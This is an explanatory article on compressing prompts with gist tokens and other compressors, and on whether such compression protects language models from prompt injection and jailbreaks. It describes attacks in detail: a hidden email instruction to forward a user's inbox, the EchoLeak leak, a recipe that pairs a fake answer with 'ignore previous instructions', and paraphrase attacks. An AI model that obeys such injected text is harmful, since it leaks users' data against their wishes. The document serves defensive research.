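# Compressing task instructions to protect language models from manipulation

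## What is being compressed, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

Prompt compression uses a component called a compressor to shorten long inputs to a large language model, such as a page of instructions or a set of retrieved documents. In hard compression, the compressor deletes or rewrites words but leaves text that a person can read. In soft compression, it produces a small number of learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model processes in place of words. Gist tokens, a kind of soft compression, are special tokens whose internal activations, after training, stand in for a whole instruction.

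Engineers built most compressors to save computation, but hope they can also improve security. If text has to pass through a bottleneck, which lets through only a deliberately reduced form of the information, a manipulative message may not fit or may lose the wording that made it work. Which attacks a proposal could stop depends on which text it compresses, and proposals that sound alike differ on this.

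### How a model reads its input

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The model passes these vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. For token *i*, the layer computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, and for each token *j* up to and including *i*, it computes a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector *v*ⱼ. The weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer scales the weights to sum to one and adds up the value vectors in those proportions.

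A prompt of *n* tokens therefore needs roughly *n*²/2 comparisons each time the model runs this calculation, and a prompt half as long needs about a quarter as many. The context window also limits how many tokens the model can take in at once. These limits make compressors commercially attractive, because a company that attaches the same 2,000 tokens of instructions to every customer's question could attach 20 vectors instead.

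Nothing in the attention formula records who wrote token *j*. Developers place special marker tokens around the system instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document, and they train models to give these parts different authority. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the training produces a tendency rather than a rule that software enforces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this with databases, where attackers once hid commands in text entered into form fields. Database engineers responded with prepared statements, which fix the structure of a command before any outside text arrives, but language models have no equivalent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor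 to the software security project OWASP, who said in June 2026 that models process their inputs as one token sequence and that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries inside it.

### The attacks

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their inbox and send mail to summarise an email. The sender has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The user cannot see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the email.

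Real systems have had this weakness. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability that became known in mid-2025. Hidden text in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data while it processed the message in the background, without the user clicking anything. Fortune (2025) described the same technique on web pages, where invisible text can contain instructions for a browsing agent to share a user's emails.

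*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the attack. Write *s* for the user's instruction, *x* for the data (here the email), and ⊕ for joining two strings end to end. In normal use the model *f* returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker leaves *s* unchanged but replaces *x* with a compromised version *x̃*, which combines the original data with the attacker's instruction and any data that instruction needs. The model then returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) and carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In the simplest version, the attacker just appends the instruction to the data. A stronger version first adds a line break and a fake answer, so that the original task looks finished, then a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and then the attacker's instruction. This combination outperformed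 the simpler attacks across the ten models and seven tasks tested.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction arrives inside third-party content that the model should treat only as data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, separates it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types something meant to override higher-priority instructions from the developer. In a jailbreak, the user wants help that the model is trained to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon, and words the request to get around the refusal. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case, so a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

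A paraphrase attack rewords a message without changing its meaning. If a filter blocks "forward the inbox", the sender can write that the auditors need a copy of everything received this year. Paraphrasing can deliver an injection or a jailbreak, and it is the main reason to doubt any defence that works by recognising phrases.

Researchers measure these defences by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless we know how hard the attacker tried. A fixed list of old attacks makes any later defence look stronger than it is, so the demanding test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are partly adaptive, because their attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the tests count the model as successful only if it withstands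 all *n*.

### Three places for a bottleneck

One proposal is to compress the trusted instruction. With *C* for the compressor, the model now computes *f*(*C*(*s*) ⊕ *x̃*). "Summarise this email" becomes a few vectors, but the model still receives the full text of the email, including the hidden order. Any protection must come from making instructions look different from data. A sender can type any words into an email but cannot type a vector, so a model trained to follow instructions only when they come as vectors would ignore the order to forward the inbox. Instruction encoders, components that process the trusted instruction separately from the data, are based on this reasoning, and their protection depends entirely on how well the model learns the distinction. Compressing the trusted instruction does little against jailbreaks, because the attack comes from a user whose instructions the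 system is supposed to accept.

Another proposal is to compress or filter the incoming prompt, which gives *f*(*s* ⊕ *C*(*x̃*)), or, for a jailbreak, *C* applied to the user's whole message. The natural targets are attacks that depend on their wording, such as a string of odd characters or a long role-play around a forbidden request. Deleting or rewriting words may break these. If many phrasings of one request shrink to the same short form, paraphrase attacks also get harder, because a filter only has to check that form. This placement is a poor fit for the email example, because the hidden order is short, plain and different from the text around it, so a compressor that keeps the most informative sentences may well keep it. A digest reading "the sender also asks you to forward the inbox" would still pass the attack to the next model, and in clearer prose than the original.

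The remaining proposal is to compress the messages that an untrusted component sends to a privileged one. The designer splits the assistant into two components. The first is a model that reads the email and has no tools. The second can send mail but sees only a message of limited length or fixed format from the first. If that message must be one of eight labels, it carries at most three bits, and an attacker who fully controls the first model can only choose among those labels, none of which means "forward the inbox". The summary can go to the user's screen without passing through the privileged component.

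Of the three placements, this one has the clearest case as a defense against indirect injection, partly because ordinary code can enforce the limit whatever the model does. The sender can still make the summary false. Some tasks also need a wider channel. For example, an assistant told to "do what my accountant asks in this email" can't help unless an instruction gets through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a general difficulty, because users give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to pick up more as they work. A jailbreak bypasses the channel entirely, since the user writes directly to the privileged component.

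Research on injection defences did not start with compression. None of the ten defences that Liu and colleagues benchmarked in 2023 uses gist tokens or any other compressor. The closest is paraphrasing the data, which is meant to break up the attacker's carefully ordered text and so belongs with filtering the incoming prompt. It was one of five methods in the benchmark that try to prevent an injection from working rather than detect it. Liu and colleagues found that these methods either stopped too few attacks or greatly reduced utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly.

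### How well models resist without a bottleneck

A bottleneck has to improve on a model that simply reads the whole email, and by late 2026 the best of those are hard to hijack. OpenAI measures this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play and described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The company's own document for the models in ChatGPT is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reported its results: GPT-6 Sol, the model for most paying users, withstood 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the generation before. Turned into attack success rates, the figures look like this:

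| Model | Figures from | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Most of the remaining weakness is to indirect injection, the kind in the email example. Indirect attacks succeed more than ten times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits Astra's gains to adversarial training, in which GPT-Red generates attacks and the model trains to resist them while still completing the legitimate task.

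That is also a reason for some caution about the table, because GPT-Red is used for both training and testing. An outside security company, Gray Swan, ran 1,810 curated attacks against a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's attack success rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's internal test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The two tests differ in several ways, and familiarity with GPT-Red's style is only one possible explanation for the gap, but Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist a new attacker.

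Weaker models do much worse. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted hostile instructions in the files, settings and terminal output that agents meet during long software tasks. Across 19 models, the mean attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed checks did. By the first measure, individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were behind the frontier when the benchmark appeared. General ability predicted resistance only weakly (the correlation between attack success and scores on a standard knowledge test was −0.28). *INFUSE* also tested a simple alternative to compression, strengthening the wording of the prompt. On a subset of cases chosen because attacks often worked there, this cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, with uneven losses in utility. A compressor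 that takes an older model from 58% to 14% therefore does no better than a more strongly worded prompt.

Even low success rates add up over many attempts, and emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt on GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87% chance, an attacker would reach even odds after 24 messages. For Astra, at 0.21%, it would take about 330. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because real attempts are not independent: a message that fails or succeeds once will tend to do so again. Still, they explain why some security researchers are unmoved by defence rates close to 100%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model itself to separate instructions from data, citing the record of delimiters and injection detectors against adaptive attacks. This is unproven, and Astra's numbers are better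 than anything in that record. If it is right, though, it counts against compressed instructions about as much as against ordinary training, because both still rely on a learned model to determine which instructions to follow. The conjecture does not apply to a size limit that ordinary code enforces between two components.

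## How can an instruction be squeezed into a few vectors, and what is lost?

Compressing a trusted instruction such as "Summarise this email" means finding vectors that make the model behave as if it had received the words. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) introduced the best-known method, gisting, to save computation. The language model learns to compress its own instructions, so gisting needs no separate compressor.

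### Gisting step by step

Each training example has an instruction *s*, some data *x* and a correct answer *y*. Mu and colleagues insert one or more gist tokens *g* between the instruction and the data, so the model processes *s*, *g* and *x* in that order and then generates *y*. They also change the attention mask, the rule for which earlier tokens each token can draw on. The gist mask sets the attention weight on instruction tokens to zero for every token after the gist tokens, so those later tokens can't draw on the instruction directly. This change takes about ten lines of code.

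Ordinary training then adjusts the model to make the correct answers more probable. The correct answer depends on the instruction, and information about the instruction can now reach the answer only through the gist tokens. The model therefore learns to store that information in the gist tokens' key and value vectors, without anyone specifying what the vectors should contain.

Mu and colleagues also describe the goal as a formula. Write *G*(*s*) for the gist of instruction *s*. Across many instructions and many pieces of data, training should minimise the average of

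*D*ₖₗ( *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) ‖ *p*_G(*y* | *G*(*s*), *x*) ).

Here *p* gives the probabilities of possible answers when the model has the full instruction, and *p*_G gives them when it has only the gist. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Mu and colleagues approximated this by training on answers that versions of GPT-3 had written. The formula compares only answers, so it does not reward keeping the instruction's wording.

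The trained model can compress a new instruction without further training. An operator runs the instruction through the model once, saves the gist tokens' keys and values at every layer, and discards the instruction. For each later request, the model loads this cache and continues from there.

In the email example, suppose that the instruction has four tokens, followed by one gist token and 300 tokens of email, including the hidden order to forward the inbox. The mask then allows the following:

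| Token being updated | Can draw on the instruction? | Can draw on the gist token? | Can draw on the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email token | No | Yes | Earlier tokens only |
| Answer token | No | Yes | Yes, all of it |

The gist token comes before the email, so nothing in the email can change its vectors. The same is true of an ordinary instruction placed before the email, if the model processes each token using only the text up to that point. The hidden order still reaches the model at full length, so gisting alone gives no protection here. Mu and colleagues did not train the model to follow only instructions that arrive as gist tokens.

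A gist token has far more raw space than the instruction it replaces. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Mu and colleagues used stores 262,144 numbers (1.05 megabytes) in its cache for each token, while an instruction of 26 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, fits in about 50 bytes. If a detail is lost, it is probably because training did not teach the model to store or use it. The limit on an eight-label message, by contrast, holds however the model is trained.

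### How well gisting worked in 2023

Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL on about 130,000 examples covering about 105,000 different instructions. They compared each gist model with the same model trained without the mask, and asked ChatGPT which answer was better. A win rate of 50% means that, by this measure, compression did not make the answers worse.

| Instructions | LLaMA-7B | FLAN-T5-XXL |
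|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, with new data | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Unseen, from the same source | 49.7% | 46.2% |
| Unseen, written by people | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The instructions written by people averaged 26 tokens, and the models compressed each into a single gist token, hence the widely quoted 26-fold figure. When Mu and colleagues withheld the instruction, the win rates on this set were 22.2% and 29.6%. Replacing it with its most distinctive keyword did about as badly. So one gist token kept most of the benefit of an unfamiliar instruction, though noticeably less for FLAN-T5. Human raters gave similar results on 100 of these instructions (52.3% for LLaMA and 40.6% for FLAN-T5). Extra gist tokens hardly helped, and ten sometimes did worse than one.

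The instructions tested were short, and the models were weak by current standards. Gisting cut computation by 40% compared with processing the instruction afresh each time, but most operators already cache the full instruction, and LLaMA ran only about 1% faster with gisting than with that caching. The larger gain was in storage, because an operator could keep 26 times as many cached prompts in the same memory.

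### What other compressors learn to keep

Gisting preserves whatever affects the answers in its training data. Other soft compressors have different training goals, and these largely determine what survives.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained their compressor to preserve the text itself. A lightly modified copy of the language model processes a passage followed by 128 memory tokens. Its outputs at those tokens, called memory slots, go to the original model in place of the passage. In the main stage of training, the original model has to reproduce the passage from the slots and continue it past its end. A later stage uses 240,000 examples, each consisting of a passage, a prompt and a response.

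When the model reconstructed 512 tokens of normal text from 128 slots, it scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, but it scored 0.2 with 512 random tokens. The slots work for prose because the model has learned which words tend to follow which and can fill in the rest. It can't use those patterns to fill in an access code or an account number.

Ge and colleagues compare the remaining errors to those of a person reciting from memory. In their example, "The results prove" harmlessly became "The experimental evidence proves", but in the same sentence, the finding that a method "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning" became the nonsensical "behaves like us to the same extent". A high overlap score can hide an error like that. In a more practical test, Llama-2-7B-chat responded to prompts about a passage, and GPT-4 compared its answers from 128 slots with its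 answers from the full text. The answers from the slots lost 45.4% of the comparisons and won 19.6%. With 256 slots, which is only twofold compression, wins and losses were about equal.

AutoCompressors, which Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, introduced, learn to preserve what helps predict the text that follows. The model splits a long document into segments of up to 2,048 tokens and produces 50 summary vectors for each. It places the vectors from all earlier segments in front of the next one, and training minimises

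−(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜⁱ | *x*₁ⁱ, …, *x*ₜ₋₁ⁱ, *σ*₍<ᵢ₎),

where *x*ₜⁱ is token *t* of segment *i*, *σ*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the earlier summary vectors, and *N* is the total number of tokens. The topic and style of a document affect every later sentence, so vectors that store them lower this average a great deal. A condition that matters only once barely changes it.

Chevalier and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their Llama-2 version scored 5.40 on the last part of a document without any earlier text, and 5.08 with 100 vectors made from the preceding 4,096 tokens. A comparison model given only the last 512 tokens as plain text scored 5.06, and one given all 4,096 scored 4.80. The 100 vectors therefore helped prediction about as much as the last eighth of the text they replaced.

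Pilchen, Grave and Perez (2025), in *ARC-Encoder*, wanted to compress text for many uses without altering the main model, because retraining that model for compression can damage its other abilities. Their separate encoder turns a text into a quarter or an eighth as many vectors as it has tokens, and these vectors replace the token embeddings that the main model would normally receive. One encoder can serve several language models through small adapter networks.

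Most vectors do not transfer between models that easily. *Say More with Less* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a simple linear layer to adapt vectors from the 2023 gist models to another model, FLAN-T5-large. On unseen instructions, FLAN-T5-large scored 19.0 for word overlap with reference answers when given these vectors, compared with 18.4 with no instruction and 32.3 with the full one. The paper's own compressor, an extra encoder trained for FLAN-T5-large, reached 30.1. It did less well on instructions written by people, scoring 14.0, compared with 18.8 with the full text and 10.3 with none.

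Li and colleagues' encoder processes the instruction together with the data. In the email example, the hidden order would therefore pass through the compressor, and the sender could influence the vectors that represent the user's instruction. The gist mask prevents this, so two systems that both compress the instruction can differ greatly in [what an attacker can reach].

The best evidence that the training goal matters comes from *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small cache for each document while keeping the model fixed. With a cache trained to predict the document's text, the model could recite the document perfectly using 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache, but it answered other kinds of questions poorly. A second version was trained on synthetic conversations about the document, so that the model's outputs would match those it gave with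 the full text. It did as well as the full text on long-document benchmarks, with 38.6 times less memory. Each document needs its own training run, which is reasonable for a company's standing instructions but not for incoming mail.

### Deleting words instead

Hard compressors usually score each token and delete the ones with the lowest scores. Selective Context, from 2023, uses a language model to compute each token's self-information,

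*I*(*x*ₜ) = −log₂ *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

A word that the model gives a 50% chance carries one bit of information, and a word with a chance of one in a thousand carries about ten. Selective Context deletes the tokens, phrases or sentences that carry the least information, on the theory that the main model doesn't need text that was easy to guess. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, reviews this family of methods and notes that Selective Context halved the length of texts with little loss in summarising, question answering and conversation.

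LLMLingua, also from 2023, scores tokens with a small model such as GPT-2. It first divides a length budget among the parts of the prompt, then deletes tokens in repeated passes, taking into account the tokens already kept. LLMLingua reported up to 20-fold compression with little loss on tests of reasoning and conversation. LLMLingua-2 replaces the score with a classifier that labels each token "keep" or "discard" using the text on both sides of the token. The classifier's training data came from GPT-4's compressions of meeting transcripts.

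These methods work with any model, including those available only through a company's interface, and a person can check the text that is left. Their weakness is that the scoring rule can remove something like a closing bracket, which a language model can guess but the software that carries out a command usually can't.

### What goes missing first

Exact wording is one of the first things lost. Mu and colleagues gave their FLAN-T5 gist model a list of news categories and asked it to choose one for a headline about an art exhibition. The list contained "Arts & Culture", but the model answered "Culture". A program that checks the answer against the list would reject this, even though a person would accept it.

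Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, measured such losses across many tasks. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B that process a long text in segments and keep only gist tokens from earlier segments. The best design spread the gist tokens evenly through the text and kept their keys and values. Its Llama scores, each on the usual scale for the task, were:

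| Task | Full text | 4:1 | 8:1 | 32:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Summarising | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Recalling planted details exactly | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

At fourfold compression, a team that tested only question answering would see almost no damage, while exact recall had fallen by more than half.

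Deng and colleagues identify three failure patterns. In one, which they call "lost by the boundary", the model does worse when it starts generating at the beginning of a segment, where it has only gist tokens to rely on. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored 49.8% when it started mid-segment and 31.9% when it started at a boundary.

In "lost along the way", the model finds the right passage but fails to copy all of it. Asked for a 32-digit identifier, the compressed model got the first eight digits right 77.3% of the time, the first 16 digits 52.5% and all 32 only 38.2%. Three uncompressed models had the same accuracy at every length, so once they found the identifier, they copied it without further errors. Compression had apparently spread the digits over several gist tokens, and the model could make an error at each step.

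The loss that matters most for instructions is "lost if surprise", in which vectors short of space are more likely to keep details that fit the theme of the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence into documents about a particular subject, giving that subject's special food or an eight-digit number. In a second version, the sentence was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At fourfold compression, the change of subject made no difference. At eightfold, the model recalled the related food 50.7% of the time and the unrelated one 35.8%, compared with 69.2% and 59.0% for the numbers. At 32-fold, the gap narrowed because the model did badly on both versions.

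Deng and colleagues did not test exceptions to rules, but many exceptions look like this kind of detail. For example, one line in a long refund policy might require a manager's approval for gift cards. That line departs from what the rest of the policy implies and matters only when a customer asks about a gift card. The same bias might also remove an attacker's order from an unrelated email, so it could help or hurt security depending on what is being compressed. Selective Context has roughly the opposite bias, since it deletes predictable text and keeps surprising text.

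More training on reconstruction partly helps. Deng and colleagues added a training goal that made each gist token reproduce its own stretch of text, and exact recall at fourfold compression rose from 40.6 to 62.0, still far below 93.9. At 16-fold compression, the gain was only about one point. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they expect that larger ones may lose less but could not test this.

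### Shopify's 6,000-token prompt

Soft compression is now in commercial use. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, has replaced a system prompt of about 6,000 tokens with 1,500 gist tokens. The prompt is for an agent that works with the data-query language GraphQL in Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for merchants. According to InfoQ's report on the project (2026), the technique comes from a 2022 paper and predates the gist mask.

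Shopify's engineers keep the model frozen and learn 1,500 input vectors, called gist tokens, for this one prompt. They run the same model twice on each recorded conversation, once with the full prompt and once with the gist tokens, and adjust the vectors until the second run's predictions match the first run's. Each vector starts as the average of four consecutive tokens of the original prompt, which made the initial error seven times smaller than starting from random values. The learned vectors are added to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the system needs no special mask or encoder when it runs.

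At 350 requests a minute, the median time for a full response fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds. Throughput rose by 16%, and Shopify could serve the same traffic with 14% fewer graphics processors. This is a larger gain than Mu and colleagues found over ordinary caching, mainly because Shopify's prompt is much longer. Caching avoids recomputing a prompt, but the model still has to fetch the whole cache from memory for every token it generates.

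Shopify reports no loss of prediction quality when the prompt is compressed four to one, but says quality began to fall beyond that ratio. It gives no accuracy figures. Deng and colleagues saw heavy losses in exact recall at the same ratio, but their compressor had to handle any text, whereas Shopify's vectors represent a single prompt and are trained on a large set of conversations. Shopify's result therefore applies to conversations like those in the training data, and a rule that rarely came up there would have had little influence on the vectors. Engineers can't read the vectors to check, and changing the prompt's wording requires more training. A full training run took 30 hours at first and now takes six.

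A production prompt can shrink much less when it is shortened as text. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that had to rewrite the prompt of another agent for merchants without reducing correctness. The prompt shrank by only 3.5% to 7.6% across three model families, and correctness improved in one of them.

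### Agents and their command formats

An agent's instructions are especially hard to compress because they contain tool names, argument formats and step-by-step procedures that software checks literally. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) built a benchmark, CompressAgent, to test the effects of shortening them. They wrote nine sets of agent instructions, averaging about 1,450 tokens, for jobs such as scheduling meetings, escalating refunds and restocking inventory. They compressed each set to between 75% and 10% of its length and ran three Qwen models on 225 tasks, for 15,525 runs in total. Ordinary code, rather than another language model, checked whether each task had reached the right end state without breaking a rule.

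With full instructions the agents succeeded 93.8% of the time. With compressed instructions, success depended heavily on the method:

| Method | 75% kept | 50% kept | 35% kept | 25% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whole sections, by priority | 92.4% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| Select individual rules, by risk | 80.4% | 49.5% | 39.0% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Rewrite with a language model | 92.7% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
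| Keep only the beginning | 55.4% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| LLMLingua | not tested | 10.0% | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With two of the methods, removing a quarter of the text barely reduced success and cut the estimated cost by 17% to 19%. Removing more made success collapse, partly because the instructions contained little that was optional. Hou and Yang counted 169 separate obligations in the nine sets of instructions and classed 164 as mandatory.

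LLMLingua did far worse than other methods at similar lengths. None of its 27 compressed prompts kept every identifier the agent needed. At a quarter of the original length, every run failed because the model's output was not a valid command. Hou and Yang tested only one configuration, with the old GPT-2 as the scoring model, so a newer scorer might do better. Across all methods, 79.7% of failures appeared as tool-use errors and 20.0% as commands the software could not parse. These failures are visible, but a compressed prompt that has lost a policy rule can still produce valid commands, so separate tests are needed to check whether [safety rules survive].

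The averages also hide large differences between jobs. At 35% of the original length, selecting rules by risk beat rewriting by 84 percentage points on incident triage but lost to it by 22.7 points on access delegation. Selection's average lead of 19 points was not statistically significant with only nine sets of instructions. An operator therefore can't assume that a compression ratio that is safe for someone else's agent will be safe for their own.

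Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, explain why deleting tokens is so harmful here. In one of their test environments, a simulated online shop, the agent's history contains commands such as "search[men's shoes size 10]". The brackets and verbs are easy to predict, so a method based on self-information scores them low and deletes them. The remaining text is readable English, but the shop's software rejects commands in that form. Zhang and Sun write that Selective Context and LLMLingua-2 reduced the average reward to 0.05 or less in all 17 settings they examined. However, their main results include higher scores in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, where agents with Selective Context scored 0.09 to 0.11, against 0.17 to 0.30 without compression. In the shop and in a household simulation, agents with Selective Context scored close to zero. One of the two authors works for the company that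 funded the study, and the paper promotes a rival compressor, but Hou and Yang's separate results with LLMLingua support the same conclusion.

Zhang and Sun's alternative keeps or deletes whole steps of the history. It always preserves the system instructions, the task, the current observation and the last two steps word for word. In eight of nine settings, it retained at least 75% of the reward achieved without compression. Most of that came from the fixed rule about what to keep rather than from the learned scorer that chose among the older steps.

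Cutting off the end of a prompt can remove the task itself. Johnson cut programming problems to the first 30% of their words. In one benchmark, every prompt opens with general directions, so the cut left "Write a Python function to solve" and removed the problem. A DeepSeek model's answers were 56 times as long as normal. In another benchmark, where the prompt starts with the function's name and inputs, answers were five times as long. Companies pay more for output than for input, so cutting a prompt can increase the total cost.

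Long-running agents also compress their own histories. When the context window fills up, earlier work is summarised or trimmed. This is called compaction, and it is common and drastic. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, cite a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context. They ran coding agents nearly 35,000 times with different compaction policies and three open-weight models. They always kept the system prompt and the task word for word, so any loss in these runs came from forgetting earlier work.

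On real software bugs, an agent using a Qwen model solved 53.0% without compression. Clearing old tool outputs cut token use to 57% of the original, and the agent solved 53.7%. Replacing the whole history with a summary cut token use to 59%, but the agent solved only 42.0%. On a set of command-line tasks, 11 of 12 compression policies lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, and all 12 made the agent slower. Satish and colleagues suspect that a coding agent can recover what it needs by rereading the code, while command-line work depends more on intermediate results that aren't recorded anywhere else.

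Agents with similar success rates solved different sets of tasks. One policy solved 52 of the 100 bugs and the uncompressed agent solved 53, but the policy solved seven that the uncompressed agent had missed and failed on eight that it had solved. Some of this difference is chance, since repeated runs of the same agent also differ, although Satish and colleagues counted a bug as solved only if the agent fixed it in at least two of three attempts.

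## Why might a smaller representation be harder to manipulate?

The security argument for compression comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for training a model to keep only the information in its input that predicts the target. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in 1999. Many attacks rely on details that are irrelevant to the task but still change what the model does. If a compressor discards those details, an attacker has fewer ways to manipulate the model.

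### The information-bottleneck objective

Write *X* for the input, *Z* for its compressed representation and *Y* for the correct output. The mutual information between *X* and *Z* measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*;*Z*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *z*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *z*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*z*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if *X* and *Z* are independent, and three bits if *Z* identifies which of eight equally likely messages arrived. In the form that Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) give in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, training looks for the representation that minimises

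*I*(*Z*;*X*) − *β* *I*(*Z*;*Y*).

The first term penalizes the information *Z* retains about the input. The second rewards information that helps predict the output, and *β* sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Suppose an assistant receives 64 equally likely messages: eight requests, each worded in eight ways. A code that identifies the exact message retains six bits, but only three of them help to predict the answer. With *β* = 2, this code scores 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, the same as a blank code. A code that identifies only the request scores 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, the lowest possible score, so the best code ignores wording.

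A smaller representation can make a model resistant to paraphrase. The model *f* receives only the code that the compressor *C* produces from a message. If two messages *x* and *x*′ have the same code, then *f*(*C*(*x*)) = *f*(*C*(*x*′)), so rewording a request can't change the answer unless it also changes the code.

For real text, nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a neural network can optimise. They put the weight on the compression term, so a larger weight means stronger compression. Writing *λ* for that weight (it corresponds to 1/*β*), their training minimises the average over examples of

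E[ −log *q*(*y* | *z*) ] + *λ* *D*ₖₗ( *p*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *r*(*z*) ).

The encoder turns each input *x* into a distribution over possible vectors, with a mean and a spread, and draws *z* at random from it. A second network, *q*, predicts the answer from *z*, and the first term penalises wrong predictions. In the second term, *r* is a fixed reference distribution that is the same for every input. The encoder can make two inputs distinguishable only by moving their distributions apart or narrowing them, and either change takes them further from *r* and raises the penalty. Preserving details that don't improve predictions would raise this penalty without reducing the first, so those details are lost in the randomness of *z*. IBProtector, a jailbreak defence, adapts this principle to prompts.

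### Paraphrases, exceptions and hostile meaning

The objective is an average over the training data, but an attacker chooses the input. In the example with 64 messages, the objective doesn't determine how the compressor encodes a ninth phrasing. The compressor might give it the same code as the other eight, or a code that the rest of the system has never received. The penalty that limits information is also averaged over training examples only, so an unusual input might produce a cloud far from *r* that carries much more information.

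A developer can also train for invariance directly, without a bottleneck. *RAISED* (2026), a study of prompt injection in agents, sets the goal that a defended model reading a context with an injection should behave like the original model reading the same context without it. The defended model can still use the retrieved text, as long as the attacker's part doesn't affect its behavior. This goal is closer to what a user wants than a low *I*(*Z*;*X*), which can fall without changing how the model treats injected text. However, *RAISED* considers only static attacks, which the attacker chooses without reference to the defended model.

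Too much invariance is also dangerous. A code that ignores wording must still distinguish "delete the drafts" from "do not delete the drafts", and "refund all orders" from "refund all orders except gift cards", though each pair differs by only two or three words. Image classifiers have a similar problem. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that the content of almost any image can change arbitrarily without changing a classifier's activations. It suggests that standard training is partly responsible, because it doesn't push a network to represent other features once a few are enough to predict the label.

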